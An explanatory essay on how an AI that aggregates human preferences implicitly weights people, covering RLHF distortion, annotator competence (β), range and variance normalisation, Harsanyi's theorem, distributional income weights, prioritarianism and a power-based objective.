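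Pooling loses information even when everyone is equally competent. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by dividing the highest average utility that any policy could give users by the average utility that the trained model gives them. A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take, given unlimited comparisons and utilities between 0 and 1. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility that was possible.

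The paper compares RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback. Without scoring responses, Nash learning looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat more than half the time. The table shows how distortion grows when β is large.

| Method | Free to choose any response | Must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, at most on the order of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit for some ways of pairing responses |
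| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per user | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The exact figure for Nash learning is

(β/2)·(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

If a user would choose the worst possible response over the best only 1 percent of the time, β is about 4.6 and this comes to 2.34. For RLHF without the constraint, the guarantee is 2.34 squared, or about 5.5.

Some loss is unavoidable because the curve that links utility gaps to choices flattens as the gaps grow. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population like this one. With β at 4.6, about 2.3 percent of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from the rest. Everyone else gets 0 from the special response and 0.01 from each of the others. The minority's gap is 100 times as large, but it moves their choices only about 43 times as far from an even split. As a result, every response,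 including the special one, wins half of its comparisons. Yet the special response has an average utility of 0.023, while the others average 0.0098. When there are many responses, a method that uses one comparison per user can do no better than picking at random to find the special one.

RLHF can do much worse when it has to stay close to the original model, as it does in practice. Suppose most comparisons involve a response c that the original model almost never gives. For 96 percent of users, c has a utility of 1, a has 0.22 and b has 0. The other 4 percent want only b. Against c, b wins 4.9 percent of the time and a wins 4.6 percent, so the reward model ranks b above a. The chatbot can't move far towards c, so it mostly gives b, which has an average utility of 0.04, when it could have given a, which averages 0.21. Pooling favours a small minority here, so its errors don't always harm minorities.

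All these bounds assume that everyone has the same β. The AI can fit Ada to this assumption by giving her Ben's β of 3 and a utility gap of one sixth, which leaves the product of the two unchanged. But the guarantee then applies to an average that includes her shrunken utilities, and the bike shed is clearly better on that average. Nash learning would also choose the shed, since it wins most comparisons. A method can therefore have the lowest possible distortion and still treat Ada's mistakes as evidence that her preferences are weak.

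Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study annotators who fall into types with different preferences. They show that the standard methods rank responses by Borda count, the chance that a random annotator prefers a response to a random alternative. They also prove that no method can learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. In one of their examples, two equally common types rate three responses:

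| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The pooled ranking wrongly puts response 1 first when β is 1, but correctly puts response 2 first when β is 0.5. Less reliable annotators produce the better ranking here because the curve is nearly straight when β is low, which brings pooled choices closer to an average. The annotators' general level of competence can therefore determine whose favourite ranks first, even when they are all equally competent.

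The ranking also depends on which responses the developer chooses to compare. Shirali and colleagues analysed 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They found that changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. Someone who selects the comparisons can influence the result without changing anyone's answers.

One of their remedies is to ask every type of user about every pair of options and learn only from the cases where all types agree. In a test with simulated users who liked long, short or medium-length text, this raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 percent. But it wouldn't help Ada, because when she and Ben agree, they choose the shed about 12 times as often as the laundry room. The logarithm of 12 is about 2.5, so the shed keeps the same lead it had in the raw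 sum.

They also argue that only an average or another weighted sum gives a definite answer, because comparisons determine each type's utilities only up to an added constant, and a rule such as helping the worst-off depends on those constants. They assume that β is known. If each type may have its own unknown β, comparisons also don't determine the unit of its utilities, and even the average no longer gives a definite answer.

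Sometimes the AI doesn't have to combine people's preferences, because a chatbot can give Ada one answer and Ben another. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to serve many overlapping groups at once, with the best possible guarantee for each. In an experiment based on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite, the group's distortion approaches 1.

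They too assume a common β. But the guarantee for each group depends only on that group's comparisons, so it should still hold if β varied between groups but not within them. People like Ada would no longer have to compete with people like Ben, though they would have to answer more questions. By the formula, a group with a β of 0.5 needs roughly 36 times as many comparisons as a group with a β of 3 for the same precision. None of this helps with the repair fund, which can pay for only one thing.

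### Dividing by competence

The most direct remedy is to divide each inferred gap by the person's β. Ben's gap of 3 and Ada's gap of 0.5 both become 1, so the decision is correctly a tie. The AI can't infer β from ordinary behaviour, so it would have to measure β on a task whose goal it already knows.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies errors. After 100 comparisons each, with both βs known exactly, the standard error of the estimated gap would be about 0.16 for Ben and 0.41 for Ada. The AI could easily overrate or underrate Ada by a third in any one decision, but it would not tend to underrate her.

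A single β may also misdescribe Ada's mistakes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a model in which people follow the Boltzmann rule 90 percent of the time and choose at random otherwise. Suppose Ada is as careful as Ben when she pays attention, but she pays attention only 27 percent of the time and otherwise chooses at random. She would still pick the laundry room 62 percent of the time, the same as with a β of 0.5. But if another choice mattered twice as much to her, she would pick the option she preferred 63 percent of the time, rather than the 73 percent expected with a β of 0.5. An AI that assumed a β of 0.5 would then infer a gap of 1.1 when the true gap was 2.

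Some proposals use reliability in the opposite way. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, suggests weighting annotations by their estimated quality or consistency. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats β as a measure of an annotator's commitment, where zero means random labels, and looks for ways to motivate annotators to do better. Relying more on careful annotators makes sense if they are all trying to report the same fact. But if they want different things, Ada's low β has already reduced her effect on the result, and a quality weight reduces it again. Developers therefore need to know whether annotators are estimating a fact or expressing a preference before deciding how to treat unreliable ones.

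Asking for ratings doesn't avoid the problem. *PEBS* (2026) reports that people use a scale from 0 to 100 differently: some spread their ratings out, others bunch them together or start from a different baseline. Pooling the ratings confuses these habits with real differences in quality, so the method estimates a correction for each rater. It pulls uncertain corrections towards the typical one, which prevents extreme estimates but gives people who have rated few things less of the correction they need. If Ada has no time to rate many things, she is probably one of them. The correction also assumes that someone who gives only ratings between 40 and 60 has a cautious style, when that person may just not care very much.

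People could exploit any correction for competence. If Ben is deliberately careless on the calibration task and careful afterwards, the AI will divide by too small a β and overestimate how much he cares.

### Scaling by range

Range scaling, also called the zero-one rule, avoids having to estimate β. It gives each person's worst outcome 0 and their best outcome 1:

(u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u)

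If a person is equally careless about everything, β multiplies both the top and bottom of this fraction and cancels out. With only the shed and the laundry room to consider, both gaps become 1 and the result is a tie. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives another reason for scaling: it stops people from overshadowing others by reporting enormous utilities.

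The result then depends on which outcomes the designer uses to find the best and worst. Suppose Ada and Ben have the same tastes in housing. Ada can afford homes that both would rate from 0 to 4, and Ben can afford homes that both would rate from 0 to 10. If the AI divides each person's utilities by the range within their own reach, the laundry room is worth 0.25 to Ada and the shed is worth 0.1 to Ben. If Ada then gets a raise and can afford what Ben can, the laundry room is worth only 0.1 to her, although what she wants hasn't changed. This violates power-invariant weighting, in favor of whoever has less.

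The effect can also go the other way, because savings protect Ben from bad outcomes as well as giving him access to good ones. If losing her job could leave Ada in a situation she would rate at −16, her range is 20 and the laundry room is worth only 0.05 to her, half as much as the shed is worth to Ben. So a designer who scales by people's own prospects lets opportunity affect the weights, and may not notice in which direction.

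Suppose instead that the AI uses one list for both of them, containing every outcome it could bring about. If those outcomes range in value from −16 to 10 for each person, both gaps are 1/26, and Ada's raise makes no difference. This keeps a person's own opportunities from affecting the scale, as long as the AI could help or harm both people equally. If it manages Ben's investments but only Ada's calendar, the outcomes it could cause will vary more for Ben, and the scale will again depend on power, through what each person has entrusted to the AI. To prevent this, the list would have to include what such a system could do for anyone.

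The longer list is also harder to use. Ada's behaviour provides evidence mostly about outcomes she can reach, but the scale depends on the best and worst outcomes, which she may never have faced. If she has come to think that a house with a garden isn't worth having, the range between her best and worst outcomes shrinks and her remaining wishes count for more. This accidentally compensates her in part for her lowered hopes.

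MacAskill and colleagues draw a related distinction between narrow scaling, which treats each decision separately, and broad scaling, which covers all the decisions that might come up. They prefer broad scaling. They focus on weighing competing moral theories, but they regard comparing people as formally the same problem. Narrow scaling treats every decision as equally important to everyone, so Ben's mild wish for a shed would count as much as Ada's need for a laundry room, even if hers were ten times as strong.

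Narrow scaling can also produce a cycle. With two options, everyone's gap is 1, so the result is a majority vote. Suppose there is also a neighbour, Cleo, and a third project, a garden. Ben ranks the shed first, then the laundry room, then the garden. Ada ranks the laundry room first, then the garden, then the shed. Cleo ranks the garden first, then the shed, then the laundry room. Compared in pairs, the shed beats the laundry room, the laundry room beats the garden, and the garden beats the shed, each by two to one.

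Broad scaling lets some decisions matter more to Ada than to Ben, but it gives each of them the same total range. If Ada's life contains deeper suffering and greater relief than Ben's, the rule scales hers down to match his. MacAskill and colleagues point out that someone might still defend scaling as fair because it stops a person with extremely strong preferences from dominating everyone else. Someone who defends it this way accepts that the scaled numbers may not measure how much people care.

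### Scaling by variance

Range scaling also sets each person's scale using only their best and worst outcomes, ignoring how they rate the rest. Suppose the AI could bring about ten outcomes. Ben rates five of them at 1 and five at 0. Ada rates the one she dreads at 0, the one she dreams of at 1, four others at 0.45 and four at 0.55. When the choice is between two outcomes that are neither Ada's best nor her worst, Ben's ratings may differ by 1 while Ada's differ by 0.1. Someone who sees most outcomes as either acceptable or unacceptable can therefore have ten times as much effect on such a choice as someone with a few extreme hopes and fears.

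MacAskill and colleagues therefore prefer to scale by variance. This method subtracts the person's average utility from the utility of each outcome, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how far the utilities typically are from that average. Ben's gap becomes 2 and Ada's becomes 0.44, so his advantage falls from 10 to about 4.6. As with range scaling, a constant β cancels out.

They offer two arguments for variance scaling, both meant to capture what it is for people or theories to have an equal say. The first measures Ada's say by how far her utilities are from being flat, because if she rated every outcome the same, she would have no effect on any decision. With ordinary straight-line distance, people whose utilities are equally far from flat have equal variance. Using the largest single departure from flatness instead gives range scaling. The second argument is based on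 voting power. Suppose the AI gave Ada slightly more weight, without yet knowing what anyone else wants. Her expected gain would be the chance that this changed a decision multiplied by how much better the new decision was for her. Variance scaling is the only rule that makes this gain equal for everyone, when the gain is measured in the same scaled utilities.

To calculate a variance, the AI needs a list of outcomes and a probability for each. If it uses each person's own chance of facing an outcome, the scale again depends on opportunity, because Ada is less likely to be offered good things. MacAskill and colleagues accept that comparing people requires one fixed set of probabilities for everyone. The designer has to choose those probabilities, and probably knows most about lives like Ben's.

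*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) raises a different objection. Variance scaling can recommend a compromise that leaves one party worse off than having no agreement, and that party would have no reason to join. A scale based on what each party would give to control the other makes bargaining part of the unit. The objection is strongest where people are free to leave, so it applies less to Ada, who can't easily leave her building.

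Range and variance scaling are also both open to lying and to the effects of irrelevant alternatives. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked on the problem with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, every normalisation of this type has both weaknesses unless it lets one person decide everything. Under range scaling, Ben can falsely claim that the shed is the best thing the AI could do and that everything else is equally bad. Or suppose someone adds a third proposal, to rent the courtyard out as a car park. Ada rates this 9 units below the shed, while Ben thinks it no worse than the laundry room. If the AI scales over the proposals on the table, Ada's gap between the laundry room and the shed falls from 1 to 0.1, Ben's stays at 1, and the shed wins. Whoever controls the list of proposals can therefore lower Ada's weight by including something she fears.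 According to the post, the search for a principled rule in a certain sense failed.

### Is there a fact to get right?

The example assumed that Ada and Ben would each gain one unit on a common scale. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show how one person's gain compares with another's. On this view, science can describe what each person would choose, but saying that Ada would gain as much as Ben is a value judgement. Caradonna and Raines (2026) report in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* that economists broadly agree that systematic comparisons need external normative judgements.

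Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, replied that whether the weights are objective depends on how much people know. To compare Ada with Ben, an observer imagines being each of them, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Observers disagree partly because they don't know enough about what makes the two different, and better psychology would reduce the disagreement. If two people were alike in everything that anyone could observe, there would be no reason to suppose that one felt more than the other.

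This is a good reply to the claim that comparisons are meaningless, and it describes fairly well how people make them. It helps less when people differ in many ways at once, as Ada and Ben do. An AI could know a great deal about both of them and still have no rule for turning that knowledge into a number. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses widely accepted axioms to defend average utility as the target for training chatbots. Those axioms support adding up people's utilities, but they don't determine the units.

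Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends comparisons between people with an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, who proposed the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice as a common unit. If an AI inferred this unit from choices, the unit would again depend on how competently each person chooses. Suppose a difference counts as noticeable when the person chooses correctly three times out of four. Ben can then notice a difference of 0.37 units, while Ada needs a difference of 2.2. The same one-unit gain is worth 2.7 noticeable steps to him and less than half a step to her, which is the original ratio of six to one. Ng's proposal concerns the happiness people feel, and a tired person who chooses badly may still feel a great deal, so an AI would have to measure feelings without relying on choices.

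Caradonna and Raines look for a common unit in preferences themselves. Suppose one more unit of some good always raises everybody's utility by one. Amounts of that good then provide a shared measure, as money does for people whose other choices don't depend on how much money they have. Often several goods meet this condition, and different ones can lead to different decisions. For choices between gambles, and with sufficiently varied preferences, Caradonna and Raines prove that every justifiable total is a sum of ordinary utilities, a sum of range-scaled utilities, a total based on logarithms, or a simple combination of these. Choosing among them takes a further economic or ethical argument. If no change would please everyone, no good can raise everyone's utility, so there is no shared unit and the method can't be used in the sharpest conflicts.

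The objection to competence as a hidden weight doesn't depend on who is right about this. Suppose Ada gets a regular schedule, sleeps better, and her β rises from 0.5 to 3, but her preferences stay the same. Her weight in the raw sum rises sixfold. This violates power-invariant weighting, and we can see that by comparing Ada only with her earlier self. If Robbins is right, a designer can't claim to have discovered the true exchange rate between Ada and Ben, but that is no reason to let the rate change when Ada sleeps better.

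## Weighting people by wealth, need or capacity for welfare

Once Ada's and Ben's utilities are on a common scale, the AI still has to decide whether a unit of gain to Ada counts as much as a unit of gain to Ben. A theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955 gives a strong reason to add up people's utilities but leaves almost complete freedom in the choice of weights, though people sometimes cite it as if it settled the question.

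### What Harsanyi's theorem proves

The theorem has three premises. The first is that each person's preferences between gambles follow expected utility theory, in which a gamble is worth the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The second is that the AI's ranking of gambles follows the same theory. The third, unanimity, is that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, the AI ranks it at least as high, and higher if it is also better for someone. Together, these premises imply that the AI must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with every weight positive.

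Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with very little mathematics. In a version of their example, Ada wants an allotment and Ben wants a parking space, and neither cares what the other gets. The AI could toss a coin and give both of them what they want on heads and neither of them anything on tails. Or it could give Ada her allotment on heads and Ben his space on tails. Each has a 50 percent chance either way, so both are indifferent between the two gambles, and the AI must be indifferent too. If the outcome in which neither gets anything has a value of 0, this means that

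W(both) = W(only Ada) + W(only Ben)

The value of helping both is therefore the sum of the values of helping each alone. But the argument doesn't establish how W(only Ada) compares with W(only Ben), and that comparison determines the weights. An AI that counted Ben's utility a million times as much as Ada's would satisfy all three premises.

Mongin (1994) states the theorem with a weaker unanimity premise, which requires only that the AI be indifferent when everyone else is. The result is still a weighted sum, but the weights needn't be positive, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi on other points but accepts that the theorem establishes at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

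Equal weights require an additional premise about impartiality. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Harsanyi also imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone and therefore gives everyone equal weight. An observer with a two-thirds chance of being Ben would instead give him twice Ada's weight.

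An online essay, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the theorem to a benevolent AI. It warns that an AI that combines preferences in any way other than a weighted sum could make a choice that is bad for everyone. That is a good reason to take weighted sums seriously, though some people reject the theorem's premises. Suppose Ada and Ben equally want the only available allotment. An AI that weights them equally would rank giving it to Ada outright as no worse than tossing a coin for it. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer. A defender of the theorem can reply that being denied a fair chance is itself a harm to Ben, and that the AI should include it in his utility.

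### Willingness to pay

Cost-benefit analysis, the usual method for evaluating public projects, seems to avoid welfare weights. Analysts measure a gain by the most a person would pay to get it and a loss by the most they would pay to prevent it, then subtract the losses from the gains. Suppose a city's planning AI is considering a late-night bus route past Ben's house. Ada would pay up to $10 a month for the bus, and Ben would pay up to $30 a month to stop it, so the route fails by $20 a month.

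How much people will pay for something depends on how much money they have as well as how much they care about it. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth less to someone with a higher income. They often make its value proportional to y^(−ε), where y is income and ε, the elasticity of marginal utility, determines how quickly the value falls as income rises. To someone with twice the income, a dollar is worth half as much if ε is 1, and 38 percent as much if ε is 1.4.

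Suppose Ada earns a quarter of the median income and Ben earns four times the median. With ε at 1.4, an extra dollar is worth about 48 times as much to Ada as to Ben. An AI that adds up dollars therefore gives each unit of Ben's utility about 48 times the weight of each unit of Ada's.

To correct for this, the AI can multiply each person's dollars by

(median income / income)^1.4

This comes to 6.96 for Ada and 0.144 for Ben. Her $10 now counts as 69.6 and his $30 as 4.3, so the route passes by about 65. It would pass with any ε above about 0.4. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates from 1.0 to 1.5, which give margins of 32 to 76.

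If the value of ε is right, these weights convert dollars into utility and count everyone's utility equally, so they don't give the poor a bonus. If Ada became as rich as Ben and her wishes stayed the same, she would offer about 48 times as much for the bus, but the weight on each of her dollars would fall by the same factor. Her wish would count as much as before, as power-invariant weighting requires. Without the weights, it would count about 48 times as much.

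Defenders of unweighted analysis say that it identifies projects that make society richer as a whole, and that taxes and benefits are a better way to help the poor. Under the weights above, saving Ada $21 of flood damage counts for slightly more than saving Ben $1,000. Both would be better off if the city protected Ben's property and he paid Ada $100. *Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* similarly argues that weighting property losses could be very inefficient. But this argument depends on somebody actually paying Ada. An AI that plans bus routes can't tax Ben, so if it favors him and the city never compensates Ada, she goes without the bus and gets nothing in return.

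### Official weights for income

The formula with the exponent of 1.4 comes from the 2023 version of Circular A-4, the guidance for American federal agencies on analysing the costs and benefits of regulations. That version allowed agencies to use the weights. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the Office of Management and Budget issued it on 9 November 2023 and applied it to proposed rules from 1 March 2024. The office withdrew it in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version, which has no such weights.

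Agencies therefore had less than a year to use the formula on new rules. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that weighting is still a good idea because it makes a dollar of impact represent the same amount of welfare whoever receives it. The paper was written by someone who worked at the Food and Drug Administration in 2024 on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

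Safety is a harder case than bus routes. Analysts value a small reduction in the risk of death by what people would pay for it, and richer people would pay more. Everyone's safety would count equally if willingness to pay rose with income exactly as fast as the income weights fell. *Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* objects to assuming that it does, and says weights based on current evidence would produce inequities in protection. If willingness to pay for safety rose only in proportion to income, the same reduction in risk would count three times as much for Ada as for Ben. An AI could avoid this by valuing a given reduction in the risk of death equally for everyone and using the income weights only for money.

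HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the United Kingdom's current guidance on appraising public spending, treats a transfer of money as a cost to one person and an equal benefit to another, so society as a whole is neither better nor worse off. With the American weights, moving $100 from Ben to Ada would instead count as a gain of about 680. But the guidance does require analysts to show which groups end up better or worse off, and Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* reports that the new edition more strongly encourages them to use distributional weights where relevant.

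The Green Book also limits most appraisals to effects on UK residents, so people living elsewhere get a weight of zero, with exceptions such as overseas aid. A rule like this can matter more than any choice of ε, because it determines whose gains and losses the analyst counts.

### Weights that preserve the existing distribution

In some climate models, the weight that unweighted dollars give to the rich appears openly in the formula. The economist Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that a competitive market produces the outcome that maximises a particular weighted sum of utilities. Each person's weight is

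wᵢ = 1 / uᵢ′(cᵢ)

where cᵢ is what person i consumes and uᵢ′(cᵢ) is the extra utility they would get from one more dollar. People who gain little from another dollar, because they already have plenty, get the largest weights.

RICE, a model that William Nordhaus and Zili Yang published in 1996, divides the world into regions and uses weights of this kind. If a model of the world economy weighted everyone's utility equally and allowed transfers, its optimal policy would move enormous sums from rich regions to poor ones, regardless of climate change. Negishi weights prevent this. Suppose people in one region consume 20 times as much as people in another, and ε is 1. A unit of utility in the rich region then counts 20 times as much, which cancels the greater value of a dollar in the poor region, so moving a dollar from one to the other adds nothing to the total.

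The economist Elizabeth Stanton criticised the practice in a 2011 paper, arguing that the weights freeze the distribution of income between regions and that most people who use the models' results don't know this. The policy a model recommends is optimal only if no redistribution can take place, but readers may think it is best for the world.

The weights also fit badly with how economists treat the future. HM Treasury's discounting guidance uses an ε of 1.0, so a dollar counts half as much if it goes to future people who are twice as rich, whereas a model with Negishi weights counts it in full if it goes to people who are twice as rich today. It is hard to see why wealth should reduce the value of a dollar for future people but not for people alive now.

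Modellers can reply that large transfers between countries are politically impossible, and that they want to study climate policy separately from global inequality. But they can rule out transfers directly and still count everyone's utility equally. Rich regions will then tend to make more of the emissions cuts in the model's optimal policy, because the same expense reduces utility less there than in poor regions.

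An AI could arrive at Negishi weights without anyone intending it. Suppose it inferred society's values by finding the weights that would make existing outcomes the best possible, much as inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behaviour. It would infer that society cares much more about Ben than about Ada. The only evidence for this would be Ben's large share of income, and the AI would then use these weights as a reason to maintain that share.

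### Priority to the worse off

Income weights can rest entirely on the idea that money matters less to people who have more of it. Prioritarians go further and hold that a gain in well-being itself matters more when it goes to someone worse off. They replace the sum of utilities with

W = Σ g(uᵢ)

where g rises with utility, but more and more slowly. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with the square root. Two people with 5 units of well-being each score 4.47 in total, whereas one with 10 and one with none score 3.16. A plain sum would rate the outcomes equally.

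A separate concern for equality can conflict with what everyone wants. Suppose the AI could give Ada and Ben 4.5 units each, or toss a coin and give 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser. If the units are the utilities that describe their choices between gambles, both prefer the coin toss, because each expects 5 units from it. The square-root rule, which adds the square roots of their utilities, scores the certain option at 4.24 and either result of the toss at 3.16, so the AI would choose the option that neither prefers. The essay on Harsanyi's theorem and CEV treats this risk as a decisive reason not to add a separate concern for equality.

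A prioritarian can answer that whichever way the coin lands, someone will end up with nothing, and that an AI that foresees this shouldn't ignore it just because nobody knows yet who it will be. Greaves notes that people who value equality of well-being for its own sake have a principled reason to reject unanimity about gambles. That seems reasonable for an AI that will have to deal with the loser afterwards, though it means overriding a choice that both people made with full information.

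Sen raised a different objection, which removes some of this conflict. The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem describe choices between gambles, and they may not be proportional to well-being. If Ada's utility is the square root of her well-being, she will prefer a certain 5 units of well-being to an even chance of 10 or nothing. Adding up such utilities gives priority to the worse off and still respects unanimity. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem links how people view risk with how inequality should be treated. It leads to utilitarianism if people are neutral about risks to their well-being, and to prioritarianism if they are cautious. Combined with impartiality, though, the theorem requires everyone to have the same attitude to risk, which they do not find credible.

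Greaves argues that much of Sen's dispute with Harsanyi is about words, because "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one. But an AI's designers still have to know what their numbers mean. If they infer utilities from Ada's choices between gambles, those utilities already reflect her caution, and taking their square root could count it twice.

Prioritarian weights are higher for people who are worse off, so they usually favour people with little power even though they aren't based on power. They still violate power-invariant weighting whenever more power makes someone better off, and prioritarians would accept this. They can also favour the wrong people if the AI measures well-being by satisfaction. If Ada has stopped wanting what she can't have, she will look content and get less weight than an unhappy millionaire.

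### Capacity for welfare

Some people may be able to feel more than others. Edgeworth argued in 1881 that a utilitarian should give more resources to those with a greater capacity for happiness. He suggested that this might justify the higher pay of skilled people and the privileges of men.

An AI can give people unequal amounts of money even if it weights their utilities equally. Suppose Ada gets ln(m) units of utility from an amount of money m, and Ben gets 2·ln(m). An AI that maximizes the unweighted sum of their utilities will give Ben two thirds of the money, because only then does the last dollar add as much utility for Ada as for him. Sen objected in the lecture *Equality of What?* that a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any income would then receive less money than someone who enjoys life easily, and so would have both a lower income and less utility from each level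 of income. An AI that gave priority to the worse off could give the disabled person more money instead.

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined the extreme case, a utility monster that gains far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. Maximising total utility would then mean sacrificing everyone to the monster. In the comments on the essay about Harsanyi's theorem and CEV, one reply is that the AI could multiply the monster's utility by a small number, which the theorem permits because it leaves the weights open. But the same correction would also give less weight to an ordinary person who suffers unusually badly. Another reply is that the example seems absurd only because nobody can imagine being the monster.

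In the 2021 paper *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom take seriously the possibility that conscious AI systems could gain much more welfare than humans from the same resources, because they might run faster than human brains, cost less to support, exist in vast numbers, and have more intense experiences.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that this needn't mean humans lose nearly everything they care about. They consider a policy that gives 99.99 percent of resources to the digital minds and 0.01 percent to humans. Measured by total welfare, this is almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might find it at least 90 percent as good as keeping everything, if digital minds made the world rich enough. The compromise depends on that enormous growth in wealth, so it wouldn't work for an AI that has to divide a fixed repair fund.

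Capacity for welfare isn't itself a kind of power, so power-invariant weighting allows an AI to take it into account. But measuring it is risky. Choices are a poor guide, since they also reflect competence, and an AI that judged by how forcefully people describe their feelings would favour the articulate. Edgeworth's examples show how easily an observer can attribute the greatest capacity to people who are already privileged. A company could influence the weighting even more directly if it were able to create digital minds with a large capacity for welfare and then claim resources on their behalf. These problems are good reasons to presume that people have equal capacities, but they don't show that all minds do.

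### Giving the most weight to the least powerful

An AI could also aim to increase people's power. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose an objective that does this and gives the least powerful people the most weight. The AI estimates how well each person could achieve a wide range of possible goals, without trying to find out what anyone wants.

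A goal is a set of states of the world in which the person would have what they wanted. For each possible goal g, the AI calculates C, the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, reduced for any delay. The calculation allows for the mistakes people make and for what others are likely to do. A person's power is then

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. The number ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. Someone who can choose with certainty between two goals has 1 bit of power, and someone who can choose between 32 has 5 bits. Because ζ is above 1, reliable control counts for more than luck. A person who can reach each of four goals with a probability of only one half has 0 bits.

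To combine people's power into a single total, P, Heitzig and Potham set out nine conditions.

| Condition | What it requires of P |
|---|---|
| Individualism | It depends only on each person's power |
| Anonymity | It doesn't depend on who has which amount of power |
| Monotonicity | It changes smoothly and rises whenever anyone's power rises |
| Independence | People whose power stays the same don't affect how two situations compare |
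| Disempowerment focus | Adding an all-powerful person leaves it unchanged |
| Delay invariance | Delaying everyone's goals equally doesn't alter which situation is better |
| Inequality aversion | Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises it |
| Limited trade-off | No gain to one person can make up for certain losses to someone who started with equal power |
| Additivity for one person | If a person's life consists of two unconnected parts, the totals for the parts add up |

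They prove that only one formula satisfies all of these, apart from the choice of unit:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over people, and ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the AI favours the weak. Given the other conditions, either inequality aversion or limited trade-off is enough for the proof. The full objective also combines P over time and across uncertain futures, with a preference for avoiding periods or outcomes in which people have little power.

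The weight on a small gain in someone's power is proportional to 2^(−ξI). Heitzig and Potham (2025) suggest setting ξ to 1 in an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. With that value, if Ada has 1 bit of power and Ben has 5, Ada's weight is 16 times Ben's. Making Ben all-powerful would raise P by less than 0.09, which is slightly less than the increase from giving Ada an extra tenth of a bit.

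This is a strong preference. The AI would cut the number of goals Ben can choose between from 32 to 16 to give Ada about 7 percent more choice. If the number of goals people can reach is proportional to their income, an extra dollar for Ada counts 256 times as much as one for Ben, compared with 48 times under the weights in Circular A-4.

But the formula only partly protects a person's last bit of power. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gains to k other people who also start with 1 bit can make up for reducing one person from 1 bit to 0, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ at 1, this protects Ada against only one other person. If two others each rose from 1 bit to more than 2, the AI would let her lose her only choice. To protect her against a thousand people, ξ would have to be about 10. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it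 by appealing to minimal individual rights.

### What it costs to ignore people's goals

Because the AI never infers what Ada wants, it can't mistake her forced choices for preferences, and it has no reason to help her less when she lowers her hopes. If a promotion becomes open to her, her power rises whether or not she applies.

The AI also can't tell which options matter to Ada. Suppose the repair fund could pay for the laundry room she badly wants or for an empty room suitable for 20 hobbies that don't interest her. The empty room might well add more to her measured power. The designers also have to decide what counts as a separate goal. If they list every flavour of yoghurt separately but treat "being healthy" as one goal, a well-stocked fridge could add more to her measured power than a doctor. Heitzig and Potham recognise this danger and suggest treating each possible state of the world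 as one goal, but the result would still depend on how finely the AI's model divides the world into states.

The objective doesn't avoid assumptions about competence either. The AI needs a model of how people behave when they have a given goal, so a low β lowers a person's measured power. This raises Ada's weight, the reverse of what happens when an AI takes her mistakes for weak preferences. It can also lead the AI to offer her less. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the AI decides how many options to show a person who follows the Boltzmann rule. The best number is about

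(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With ζ at 2, Ben, whose β is 3, would get about 19 options, and Ada, whose β is 0.5, would get one. Given two options, she would pick the right one only 62 percent of the time, which by this measure is worse than having no choice. In a richer setting, the AI might find that explaining the options or letting her sleep first would raise her power more. But an AI built to empower people could still respond to a tired person by deciding for her.

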